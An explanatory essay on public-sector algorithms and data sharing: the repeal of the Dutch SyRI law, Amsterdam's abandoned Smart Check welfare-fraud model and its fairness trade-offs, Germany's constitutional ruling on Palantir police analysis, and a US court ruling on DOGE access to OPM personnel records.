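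People could also object to an agency using their data to offer them help. The GDPR normally lets an organisation override an objection if it has compelling grounds, but under the bill the agency would always have to stop, much as a phone company must stop marketing to a customer who objects. The government considered asking for consent first but rejected the idea because the people it most wants to reach are the least likely to come forward.

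The bill would also make UWV and the SVB report each year on public values such as accessibility and inclusiveness, alongside efficiency and lawfulness. The government blames an earlier focus on efficiency and speed for leaving staff too little time to look into people's circumstances. Citizens could not rely on these public values in court, whereas the SyRI claimants won because judges enforce the right in Article 8.

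Repeal has been slow, and in September 2026, more than six and a half years after the judgment, the SyRI article was still on the statute book, though without legal force. The minister had to correct the bill in May 2026 because a clause had been added without updating the references to the two SyRI provisions, as the Tweede Kamer papers explain. The corrected version repeals both provisions from the day after publication, with retroactive effect to 5 February 2020. A committee of the lower house debated the bill on 7 September 2026, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2026).

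## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare check

The scandal over the Dutch tax authorities' hunt for fraud in childcare benefit was coming to light while judges in The Hague were considering SyRI. Working parents receive this benefit in advance to cover part of their childcare bill. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

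The repayment rules made the authorities' risk model far more dangerous. Suppose a family received 12,000 euros for the year and failed to pay 300 euros of its own share, and officials demanded back the whole 12,000. If a check costs 200 euros, an agency that counts the full demand as a gain and ignores the harm has reason to check anyone whose chance of an error is above 200/12,000, or about 1.7%. Suppose instead that a justified check recovers 2,000 euros of real overpayment and a wrongful one costs an honest family 12,000. The threshold under the formula used earlier for the welfare agency is then (200 + 12,000) / (2,000 + 12,000), or 87%, and few fraud models can single out anyone with that much certainty.

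The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that the tax authorities had used nationality as an indicator in the risk model and to look for organised fraud, and had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities for years after they should have deleted them. The tax authorities needed an applicant's nationality only to decide whether the person was entitled to the benefit, so the regulator found that using it to predict fraud was unlawful and discriminatory. It fined them 2.75 million euros in December 2021.

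### What Amsterdam wanted

Amsterdam's welfare department began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, hoping to show that a city could use one fairly. The main aim was to keep people out of debt, according to Pulitzer Center's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025). Anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, so finding a mistake before the first payment can spare them a debt. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save 2.4 million euros a year.

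Amsterdam also wanted to investigate fewer people. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home. Since then, caseworkers have read each application and sent the doubtful ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and make unannounced visits. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

A council of benefit recipients and their advocates estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent, while caseworkers flagged about 7% for investigation. Out of 1,000 applications, that would mean 30 frauds and 70 investigations. Even if the caseworkers caught all 30 frauds, they would also send investigators to 40 people who had committed none, though some of them might have made an honest mistake. A perfect model would spare those 40 people an investigation, and the city hoped its model would spare some of them.

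### How the model worked

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so that staff can see what raised a score. The city flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

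When the model flagged an application, one employee would check whether it needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too readily.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model learned to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was open to interpretation, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains. If investigators had been harsher with one group, the model would learn to associate that group with more errors. Like the records from the IRS's ordinary audits, the city's records covered only people whom someone had already decided to investigate.

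### Whose advice the city took

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a council of benefit recipients, did not. City staff presented the plan to its members in late 2021 and met them twice more. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, arguing that processing so much personal data to find so few irregularities was disproportionate. It also objected to the use of year of birth as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control.

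The developers dropped age and some other variables but continued with the project. The elected city council learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work on it. Council member Elisabeth IJmker felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

Amsterdam was much more open about Smart Check than the state had been about SyRI. The Hague judges never saw SyRI's risk model, whereas Amsterdam gave journalists several versions of Smart Check and its code. European data protection law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so Lighthouse wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and returned only totals. Lighthouse had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, the arrangement counters the claim that outsiders cannot check a fraud model without seeing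 private files or helping people cheat.

### Four measures of the same model

The city tested the first version of the model in 2022 on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse's figures show how the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
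| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but worse for Dutch applicants on the last, since flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistakes.

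City officials chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups. They thought the last measure focused too much on the model's efficiency and too little on its effect on vulnerable people. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why they preferred the second measure to the third. An honest applicant wants to know how likely the city is to flag honest people like them. On the third measure, a non-Dutch applicant's risk was 70% higher than a Dutch applicant's, compared with 29% higher on the second.

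### Why the measures conflict

The figures in the table imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the sample needed investigating. Statisticians call this share the base rate. When base rates differ between groups, a model that makes mistakes cannot treat the groups equally on every measure.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 100 applications in group A and 200 in group B contain errors. Precision is the share of flagged people who were rightly flagged, the reverse of the last measure in Lighthouse's figures.

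| | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of correct applicants flagged | Precision | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 90 | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Group B, option 1 | 120 | 80 | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Group B, option 2 | 120 | 180 | 22.5% | 40% | 60% |
| Group B, option 3 | 53 | 80 | 10% | 40% | 27% |

Under option 1, the city flags the same share of correct applicants in both groups and finds the same share of errors, but a flag is more likely to be right in group B. Option 2 makes flags equally reliable in both groups, but the city has to flag 100 more correct applicants in group B. Under option 3, the city flags the same share of correct applicants in both groups and its flags are equally reliable, but it has to miss nearly three quarters of the errors in group B while finding most of those in group A.

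The general rule follows from counting people. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of errors found and *P* the precision. The rightly flagged are a share *bs* of the group. For each of them there are (1 − *P*)/*P* wrongly flagged people. Dividing by the share of correct applicants, 1 − *b*, gives

share of correct applicants flagged = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *P*)/*P* × *s*.

If two groups have the same *P* and *s* but different *b*, the left side must differ between them, unless the model makes no mistakes and *P* is 100%. It may be possible to reduce a poor model's bias on several measures at once, so Lighthouse overstates the problem when it writes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But the city could not have equalised wrongful flagging, precision and the share of errors found across groups without a perfect model or equal base rates.

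The base rates may be unreliable because they come from investigators' findings. As with SyRI's problem districts, a group that investigators searched more thoroughly will appear to have more errors.

### Correcting the model

The first version was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team knew that the project would end if they could not fix this, so they reweighted the training data, changing how much each case counted. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom needed investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 brings both groups to 50. The analyst adjusts the remaining cases the other way, so that nationality is no longer correlated with needing investigation in the training data.

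The correction worked for nationality in tests, leaving Western and non-Western applicants with almost the same share of wrongful flags. The gap in precision between the two groups widened, as expected from the arithmetic. Parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, worried that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Such groups quickly become too small to test.

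The tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers, so the city went ahead.

### What happened with real applicants

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, and this time it investigated the people the model flagged. The number of investigations mostly rose, although the model was meant to reduce it, and investigators were hardly more likely than before to find something.

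Lighthouse suggests that the cutoff was too low. The likely reason is that more than half of the training cases had needed investigating, while caseworkers flagged about 7% of real cases. If the training data were split exactly in half, and differed from real applications in no other way, the odds implied by each score should be multiplied by 7/93. A score of 0.56, or odds of 0.56 to 0.44, would then mean about a 9% chance that an application needed investigating, rather than 56%. To flag only people with at least an even chance of needing investigation, the city would have needed a cutoff of about 0.93.

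Raising the cutoff would have solved that problem, but the model had also become biased in the opposite direction. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse also found more wrongful flags among applicants with children, a group the city had not checked.

Part of the reversal could have been chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 of them. A gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. Lighthouse describes the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants as substantial, so chance may not explain the whole reversal.

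The city's own account is more favourable. According to a summary of the final evaluation from the end of 2023 on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse's findings. If investigators do 120 checks instead of 100 and still find nothing in half of them, false positives rise from 50 to 60.

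The two evaluations may have counted at different stages, before or after an employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation. They may also have used different comparison periods. Lighthouse points out that the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. But Pulitzer Center writes that a person was also to review each application. If that person already knew the model's result, as the register's description implies for flagged applications, the review was not an independent test of the model.

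The register entry, last updated in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists its expected advantages, including that it judges applications better than staff can.

### The decision to stop

De Zwart recommended in early November 2023 that the city end the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April.

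Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted to test for about 12 more months. At the pilot's pace, that would have added several thousand applications, enough to tell a real gap from a chance one much more reliably. But it would also have meant more needless investigations. It might have been better to gather evidence by repeating the 2022 method, in which staff checked the model's choices without any effect on applicants.

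The city estimated that it had spent 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte, but the total was uncertain because its own staff had also worked on the project. If the projected savings had been achieved, the model would have paid for itself in about three months. But the model was no more accurate than caseworkers, so it was unclear where those savings would come from. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for people to have personal contact with residents.

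### The caseworkers were biased too

While testing the first model, the city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The live pilot was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers' process, which the city went back to afterwards. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called stopping the pilot a decision to return to that process. The city promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but has postponed it several times.

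People may also use profiles when they choose whom to check. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, describe how Dutch municipal officials select existing benefit recipients for review. Each year they draw up a profile by hand, such as single men with a housemate, and add random samples and cases prompted by tip-offs or other signals. Such a profile can discriminate as easily as a model can, and outsiders may have no list of weights to test. Meuwese and her co-authors think machine learning could in principle help officials meet their duty to decide carefully, but they find that agencies struggle to document and evaluate it properly.

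Amsterdam was unusual in testing for bias at all. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. According to Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI*, that model ranked people partly by their clothing and fluency in Dutch. The city eventually suspended it. The French social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias, and campaigners are taking the national welfare authority to court.

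Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has also told MPs about a limited live test of a model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, staff should review. Amsterdam's experience suggests that MPs should ask for evidence that caseworkers and the model assessed the same claims independently, and that the department chose its fairness measure before it saw the results. The department should also review some claims at random, as the IRS does with tax returns. A small test can show that a model flags too many people, as Amsterdam's did, but it cannot easily show that a model treats small groups fairly.

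### Should governments ban it?

Amnesty International called in June 2026 for a ban on AI risk-profiling systems, which it considers discriminatory. It says they may produce misleading results that violate international human rights law, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026). Amnesty had earlier investigated benefit checks in Denmark, where an algorithm called Really Single tries to predict whether people claiming extra payments for single people really live alone. One of its indicators is an "unusual" living pattern. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes a person who compared being under investigation there to "sitting at the end of the gun".

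Supporters of a ban can also point out that testing may come too late. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, researcher Hilde Weerts says that it is almost impossible to prevent discrimination in algorithms completely, and that one can only really establish it after it has happened. Weerts still finds it difficult to say whether governments should stop using algorithms to detect fraud, but suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

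Governments reply that fraud is expensive, as the Dutch state argued in the SyRI case. They also rely on regulation. In an answer to MPs published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government said that the EU's AI Act would ban uses of AI that posed unacceptable risks to human rights. Suppliers of high-risk systems would have to show in advance that the systems met requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight. Amsterdam had already done much of this voluntarily, with impact assessments, a bias test and staff to check the results. These measures did not prevent the failure, but monitoring during the pilot revealed it.

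The Amsterdam evidence does little to support the governments' argument about losses. Large losses justify a model only if it finds more of the money, or finds as much with fewer needless investigations, and neither Lighthouse's figures nor the reporting shows that Smart Check did. The governments' argument about human bias is stronger, because the caseworkers' record was poor and a ban on AI would not improve it.

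The strongest argument for a ban is that Amsterdam consulted widely, published its model and corrected its data, yet still could not show that the model was fair. Other agencies are unlikely to do better with less effort. But one pilot with a badly set cutoff is weak evidence of what a better model could do, so the case for a general ban has to rest mostly on rights. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews public algorithms, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without characteristics such as gender.

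Choosing people at random would avoid profiling, but if 3% of applications are fraudulent, 97 of every 100 people checked would have committed no fraud. To find all the fraud, the city would have to investigate everyone, which is close to what it did before 2007.

Making investigations less harmful would help everyone who is wrongly flagged, whether a person or an algorithm chose them. Amsterdam says that it has tried to stop punishing people for mistakes, but that national law requires municipalities to punish them. De Zwart would also change the purpose, and asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to social assistance but have never applied.

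## Pooled government records in court: German police and US personnel files

Amsterdam scored people who had just applied for a benefit. Police forces and central governments often want a broader tool that lets an official search everything the state has already recorded about anyone. Germany's constitutional court limited police use of such searches in February 2023. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that an American agency had broken the law by opening its personnel files to agents of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led. Both cases concerned who could search records the state already had, and for what purpose.

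### What Hessendata lets police do

The German state of Hesse bought the American company Palantir's Gotham software in 2017 and named its version Hessendata. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the platform automatically copies three police databases, which hold records from criminal investigations, information kept to prevent future crimes, and case management data for every case the police handle. It also takes in phone traffic data, including lists of phones that connected to a particular mast, the contents of seized phones, and internal police messages. Officers can request other sources, such as files from other states or, with a court order, data from social networks.

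If an officer finds a phone number in a suspect's notebook, a single search might show that the number's owner once reported a burglary, later witnessed a car accident in the suspect's street, and had her phone switched on near the scene of a robbery. Each fact is innocent and is stored in a different system, but together they make her look worth investigating. *One of four German states ends Palantir contract* (Monroy, 2026) reports that Herbert Reul, interior minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, whose police also use Gotham, says it gathers in minutes what would otherwise take investigators weeks.

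The neo-Nazi group NSU murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007, and police forces across Germany failed to put together what they knew. When Hesse wrote a law for the platform in 2018, its government cited the case as evidence that police miss warnings when their data is kept in separate databases.

By December 2022 the platform had 2,099 authorised users, who consulted it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 2,000 of these, police were trying to avert a danger. In the other 12,000 they were taking precautions against future crimes, and the court's ruling concerned the power to use the platform for this purpose. Hamburg had passed an almost identical law in 2019 but had never used it.

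### Why searching old records is a new interference

The complainants relied on the right to informational self-determination, which broadly means that people may decide who uses information about them, and for what. The German constitution does not mention this right, but the court derived it from the protection of personality and human dignity in a 1983 case about a census. Its role in Germany is much like that of the right to private life in the SyRI case.

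Hesse's law covered only data that the police had obtained lawfully. The court held, for two reasons, that this was not enough to justify the state's intrusion.

One principle is purpose limitation. Police may reuse information as a lead if the same authority is doing the same task to protect the same interests. For a different purpose, the court asks whether the constitution would allow the police to collect the information again for that purpose by equally intrusive means. For example, detectives who tapped a phone to stop a murder could not search the recordings for evidence of shoplifting, because police may not tap phones to investigate shoplifting. The rules are stricter for recordings from bugged homes and data from hacked computers. To follow these rules, the police have to label each record with its origin, which is difficult once a platform has mixed millions of records.

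The other reason is that analysis can produce knowledge that was in none of the files. The judges noted that purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of the reading and linking, so how much the police could find out depended on how much of this work they could do. Software removes that limit. The court considered making the police more effective a legitimate aim, but the software also lets them build profiles of people's movements, behaviour and relationships that no manual search could produce. Analysis is therefore a separate interference that needs its own justification.

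The software affects everyone whose data it processes, including people whose names it never shows an officer. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, argued in an opinion on Hesse's police law that even a manual search must count as affecting everybody in the merged database, because outsiders cannot tell which records the software searches. The judges partly agreed, treating the use of anyone's data as an interference, but a less severe one if the software discards the record within seconds and no police action follows.

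### How much danger police must show

The court accepted that data analysis was suitable for preventing serious crime and that no milder method worked as well. It then had to decide whether the benefit justified the interference with rights, and held that this depended on how severe the interference was. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), a summary of the ruling, lists the data police may use and what they may do with them as the two main influences on severity.

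Legislators can make an interference milder by excluding records of witnesses and victims, biometric data, or anything from intelligence services or social networks. They can also set deletion dates, limit access to a few trained officers, or require an officer to add each file by hand. Looking up a known name in several databases is fairly mild. An open search for statistical oddities is much more serious because it starts without a suspect. Rating how dangerous a particular person is counts as especially serious, while software that only identifies dangerous places is usually much less so. Self-learning systems need extra safeguards because their users may be unable to work out how they reached a result.

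The more severe the interference, the stronger the grounds that police need.

| What the law lets the software do | What police may use it to protect | What must exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Process broad data with powerful methods | Especially weighty interests, such as life, limb or liberty | An identifiable danger |
| Process limited data with limited methods | Interests of considerable weight, such as preventing fairly serious crimes | An identifiable danger |
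| Process limited data with limited methods | Especially weighty interests | Possibly something less than an identifiable danger |
| Find only what police could realistically have found by hand, or only dangerous places | Whatever the purpose of the original data allows | Purpose limitation may be enough |

An identifiable danger is a lower standard than an imminent one, but it requires more than a general worry about burglaries. In a 2016 ruling on the Federal Criminal Police Office, the court explained that police need facts that point to a particular kind of event in the foreseeable future and to particular people likely to be involved.

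Statistics also support this requirement. Suppose a pool covers a million people, 100 of whom are planning a serious crime, and a search for suspicious patterns flags 80 of them and 0.5% of everyone else. The police get about 5,080 names, of which fewer than 2 in 100 are plotters. If the police instead already know of one plot and search only the 200 people connected with it, ten of whom are involved, the same detection and error rates would produce about nine names, eight of them correct.

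### What the judges struck down

The laws in Hesse and Hamburg did not limit the data or the methods, so they should have allowed analysis only on the strictest grounds, but neither did. Hesse's police said that in practice they analysed data only when they suspected that someone had already committed a serious offence and expected similar ones to follow. The judges replied that this practice was still not aimed at an identifiable danger. The law's list of offences also included preparatory acts, which may be a long way from harming anyone.

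As in the SyRI case, the judges looked at what the laws permitted, including data mining, artificial intelligence and predictions about individuals, although both states could say that their software was less powerful than that. Hamburg had written "interpretation" instead of "analysis" to rule out self-learning systems, but the judges found this too vague.

The court declared Hamburg's provision void but let Hesse keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest. Until then, officers in Hesse could use it only if they suspected a particularly serious crime and expected similar ones that would endanger people's lives or the security of the state. They had to explain this in writing each time and could not use information from phone taps, bugged homes, undercover officers or similar sources.

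The ruling did not cover everything critics objected to. The judges left the power to avert dangers in place. They did not decide whether Hesse's safeguards on transparency and artificial intelligence were adequate, because the complainants had not argued those points fully enough.

### The laws that followed

Bäuerle (2026) points out in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* that the court had not rejected the tool outright in nearly three dozen earlier decisions on security agencies' use of information either. It usually tells legislators to repair the law. This ruling led to a wave of new legislation, because other states and the federal government also wanted the power and the court had just explained how to grant it.

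GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* presents the complainants' side. GFF, a civil liberties organisation that brought the original cases, lodged a complaint against Hesse's amended law in June 2024, arguing that it leaves essential rules to the police. Under the 2023 ruling, legislators may delegate details, but they must set the basic limits on data and methods themselves and ensure that the authorities publish the rest. In July 2025 GFF also challenged Bavaria's law. It says that Bavarian police had used their Palantir platform, VeRA, for at least a year with no legal basis. Both complaints are pending. North Rhine-Westphalia amended its law extensively in late 2025, and in February 2026 the court declined to hear GFF's complaint against that state, which does not mean it found the law sound.

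Baden-Württemberg's police also signed a contract with Palantir before their state parliament, the Landtag, had debated the necessary law. They signed in March 2025, and the first debate took place that October. According to the Landtag, the police considered the need urgent because even with a large staff they could hardly search their records fast enough in a crisis. heise's *Baden-Württemberg decides on the use of Palantir* reports that the state's data protection commissioner had not yet examined the software when the decision was made.

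Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of the limits the court offered them, above all the choice of which data to include. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, goes further. He regards the permanent merging of files as a serious interference even before anyone runs a search, since the pool contains victims, witnesses and bystanders as well as suspects. In his view this alone makes the laws unconstitutional, because they set neither time limits for storage nor conditions for including a person. Hesse had told the court that its platform regularly synchronises with the source databases and so respects their deletion dates. This answers part of the objection, but it does not explain why the pool should include an accident witness at all.

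The federal government wants similar powers. Its bills would extend automated analysis to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, criticises them for leaving open how people could get effective protection from discrimination or go to court. A change to the code of criminal procedure would add powers for investigating past crimes. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, objects that its thresholds are too low and that investigators would not need a judge's approval. By the Bundestag's first reading in July 2026, opponents had gathered more than 167,000 signatures, according to Baack (2026), in *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*. Such tools will also usually count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, as Pfeffer (2026) explains in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*.

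Much of the political argument has been about Palantir itself. In November 2026 North Rhine-Westphalia chose the Munich company Celonis to replace Palantir when its contract ends in October 2027. Hesse's licence is also due to expire in 2027, according to ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026). According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, Bavaria expects to extend its contract for a year because it sees no European replacement yet.

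A German supplier would reduce one risk that the constitutional court mentioned, that a private company or foreign state might gain access to the data unnoticed. The severity of the interference would not change, because it depends on which records the police join and how they search them. Tom Jennissen of the civil rights organisation Digital Society makes a similar point to Monroy, saying that the core problem is automated processing and that Palantir merely has a particularly bad reputation. Schalamon (2026) reports in *Herbert Reul fordert europäische Alternative zu Palantir-Software* that Reul has called it mad to give up modern technology for preventing crime, while asking for a European alternative.

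### The Privacy Act and the order against silos

American law regulates individual disclosures of records. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, a federal agency may not disclose a record about a person without that person's written consent unless one of twelve exceptions applies. The rule covers files that the agency retrieves by name or by a number such as a Social Security number. The exceptions include requests from courts, Congress and law enforcement, and access by the agency's own staff who need the record for their duties. Agencies may also disclose records for a publicly announced "routine use" that is compatible with the reason for collecting the data. This compatibility requirement is a looser version of purpose limitation.

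Agencies must also keep their files secure. Since 1988 the Act has required them to verify most computer matches and let people contest the results before cutting their benefits. Australia's unlawful debt notices show why such a rule is useful. But the Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so other immigrants must rely on other laws.

President Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025 and told agencies to give it full and prompt access to their unclassified records. A second order on 20 March, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, told agencies to share such records with designated officials across the government and to remove guidance that hindered this. It also demanded "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. This went well beyond Kim, Trimi and Chung's 2014 advice to join departmental data.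 But the order applied only as far as the law allowed, and an executive order cannot repeal the Privacy Act.

### Twenty people with the keys to the personnel files

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. The EFF, a digital rights group whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, says a 2015 breach exposed the personal information of 22.1 million people. From January 2025, OPM gave DOGE agents access to the systems holding these records. Federal employees and their unions sued on 11 February.

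Judge Denise Cote blocked the access in June 2025 while the case continued. She described some of the agents as "notably young and inexperienced", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Workers Must Be Named in Data Access Lawsuit, Judge Orders* (2026). On 20 October 2026 she ruled that OPM had broken the Privacy Act's disclosure and security provisions.

The government argued that the agents were OPM employees and so fell under the exception for an agency's own staff. That exception also requires a need for the records, which OPM could not show. SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026) reports that OPM had given twenty people administrator-level access, although they had not completed the required privacy training and some protective rules forbid giving staff more access than their work requires. The government also cited its plans to modernise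 OPM's technology, but Cote found no evidence that those plans had prompted the hurried access, according to Trujillo's *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (2026).

The plaintiffs did not have to prove that anyone had misused their files. In her 2025 ruling, Cote located the violation in "the intrusion and not the misuse of the data" and stressed that the employees had "no ability to opt out" of OPM's systems, according to Privacy Daily's *District Judge Rules DOGE Lacks Need for Access to OPM Data* (2025). Treating access itself as a harm also makes practical sense, because wider access can make a breach more likely. Suppose that twenty extra administrators raised the yearly chance of another breach on the scale of 2015 by one percentage point, and that each victim lost the equivalent of 100 dollars in time and worry. The expected harm would be about 22 million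 dollars a year, even if none of the twenty misused the data.

Cote has not yet decided on a remedy. According to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026), the government says that no DOGE agent still has access to the plaintiffs' records, that OPM found no evidence that anyone extracted them, and that the court therefore need not order anything. Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want any copies deleted. In *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), they also ask the court to stop OPM from opening records to staff merely because those staff "need to be prepared" for later tasks. This limit could matter more than deletion, because almost any official could claim such a need.

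The government won on one claim, that DOGE had acted beyond its legal powers, which the plaintiffs had not pressed at this stage. The government had earlier argued that OPM's new security rules made the whole lawsuit pointless. Cote answered that officials could withdraw those rules once the case was over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*.

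### Where the government did better

Other judges have let DOGE keep its access. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed its staff at the Social Security Administration to see personal records while a lawsuit continued, after a judge in Maryland had mostly limited them to anonymised data. That August a federal appeals court lifted an injunction covering OPM, the Treasury and the Education Department, partly because the judges found it plausible that people modernising an agency's computers need wide access to them. Both rulings were provisional, whereas Cote decided her case after seeing much more evidence of what the agents had done.

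In March 2026 the government won a final ruling over DOGE's access to the Treasury's payment system. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly held that the unions had not identified a "final agency action", a settled decision that a court can review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so she did not have to decide whether the access was lawful, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026). Later that month Judge John Bates refused to rule for either side in a case about the health and labour departments and the consumer finance regulator. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* explains that the two sides still disputed basic facts, such as whether DOGE's people worked for those agencies.

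Court rulings on records that agencies share with immigration officers have been equally mixed. In May 2025 one judge in Washington refused to block an agreement between the IRS and the immigration service. In November, after the IRS had handed over the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers, Kollar-Kotelly suspended the sharing because the IRS had probably not met tax law's strict conditions for such disclosures.

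In August 2025 a San Francisco judge barred immigration officers from using the suing states' records from Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. That December he let the officers have basic details such as addresses, which he found the law allowed, but not medical information. In October 2025 another San Francisco judge stopped the Agriculture Department from cutting funds to states that refused to hand over records of people receiving food aid.

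American judges in these cases asked whether a statute allowed the particular disclosure, whether the recipients needed the files, and often whether the plaintiffs could sue at all. They seldom asked the central question in Germany, which was whether the benefits of combining the records justified the harm to people's rights. As a result, protection varies with the type of record. Tax returns have their own detailed secrecy law, while a payment file may be open to anyone the agency lets in, unless someone can bring a suitable lawsuit.

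### What pooling can and cannot do

The financial argument for sharing records is strong. GAO put the federal government's improper payments at about 162 billion dollars in fiscal 2024. Some of these occur because one agency lacks information that another holds. Few people would object to sharing death records to stop payments to the dead. The Treasury gained temporary access to Social Security's complete death records in December 2023, and reported in January 2025 that five months of checks had prevented or recovered more than 31 million dollars.

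Sharing records can also spare people paperwork. American students applying for financial aid now agree to let the IRS send their tax data directly, which helped cut the application from more than 100 questions to fewer than 50. Many schools enrol children for free meals automatically if their family already receives food aid. Some families get help sooner, and others get help they would have given up on or never asked for. The Dutch plan to find people who are missing out on benefits has the same aim.

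But in each of these cases the agency knows in advance which fact it needs. The Treasury needs to know whether a person has died, and a school needs to know whether a family gets food aid. Neither needs a platform that lets an analyst browse everything. Pooling records would also miss many errors. Few government databases record where a child sleeps, for example, so joining them would not settle many disputed claims for American tax credits. Other improper payments result from missing paperwork rather than from facts held by another department.

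Police have a better argument for a permanent pool. Officers looking for an unknown attacker cannot know whether the vital clue will be a number plate, a phone or an old complaint from a neighbour, and people could die while they request files one at a time. Police mistakes are also more dangerous, since an innocent person may face covert surveillance or armed officers at the door. The German thresholds reflect both points by allowing the broadest searches when lives are at stake and there are facts to justify them. They would work better if the pool left out people who had merely reported a crime or seen an accident, and police could request those records when a case required them.

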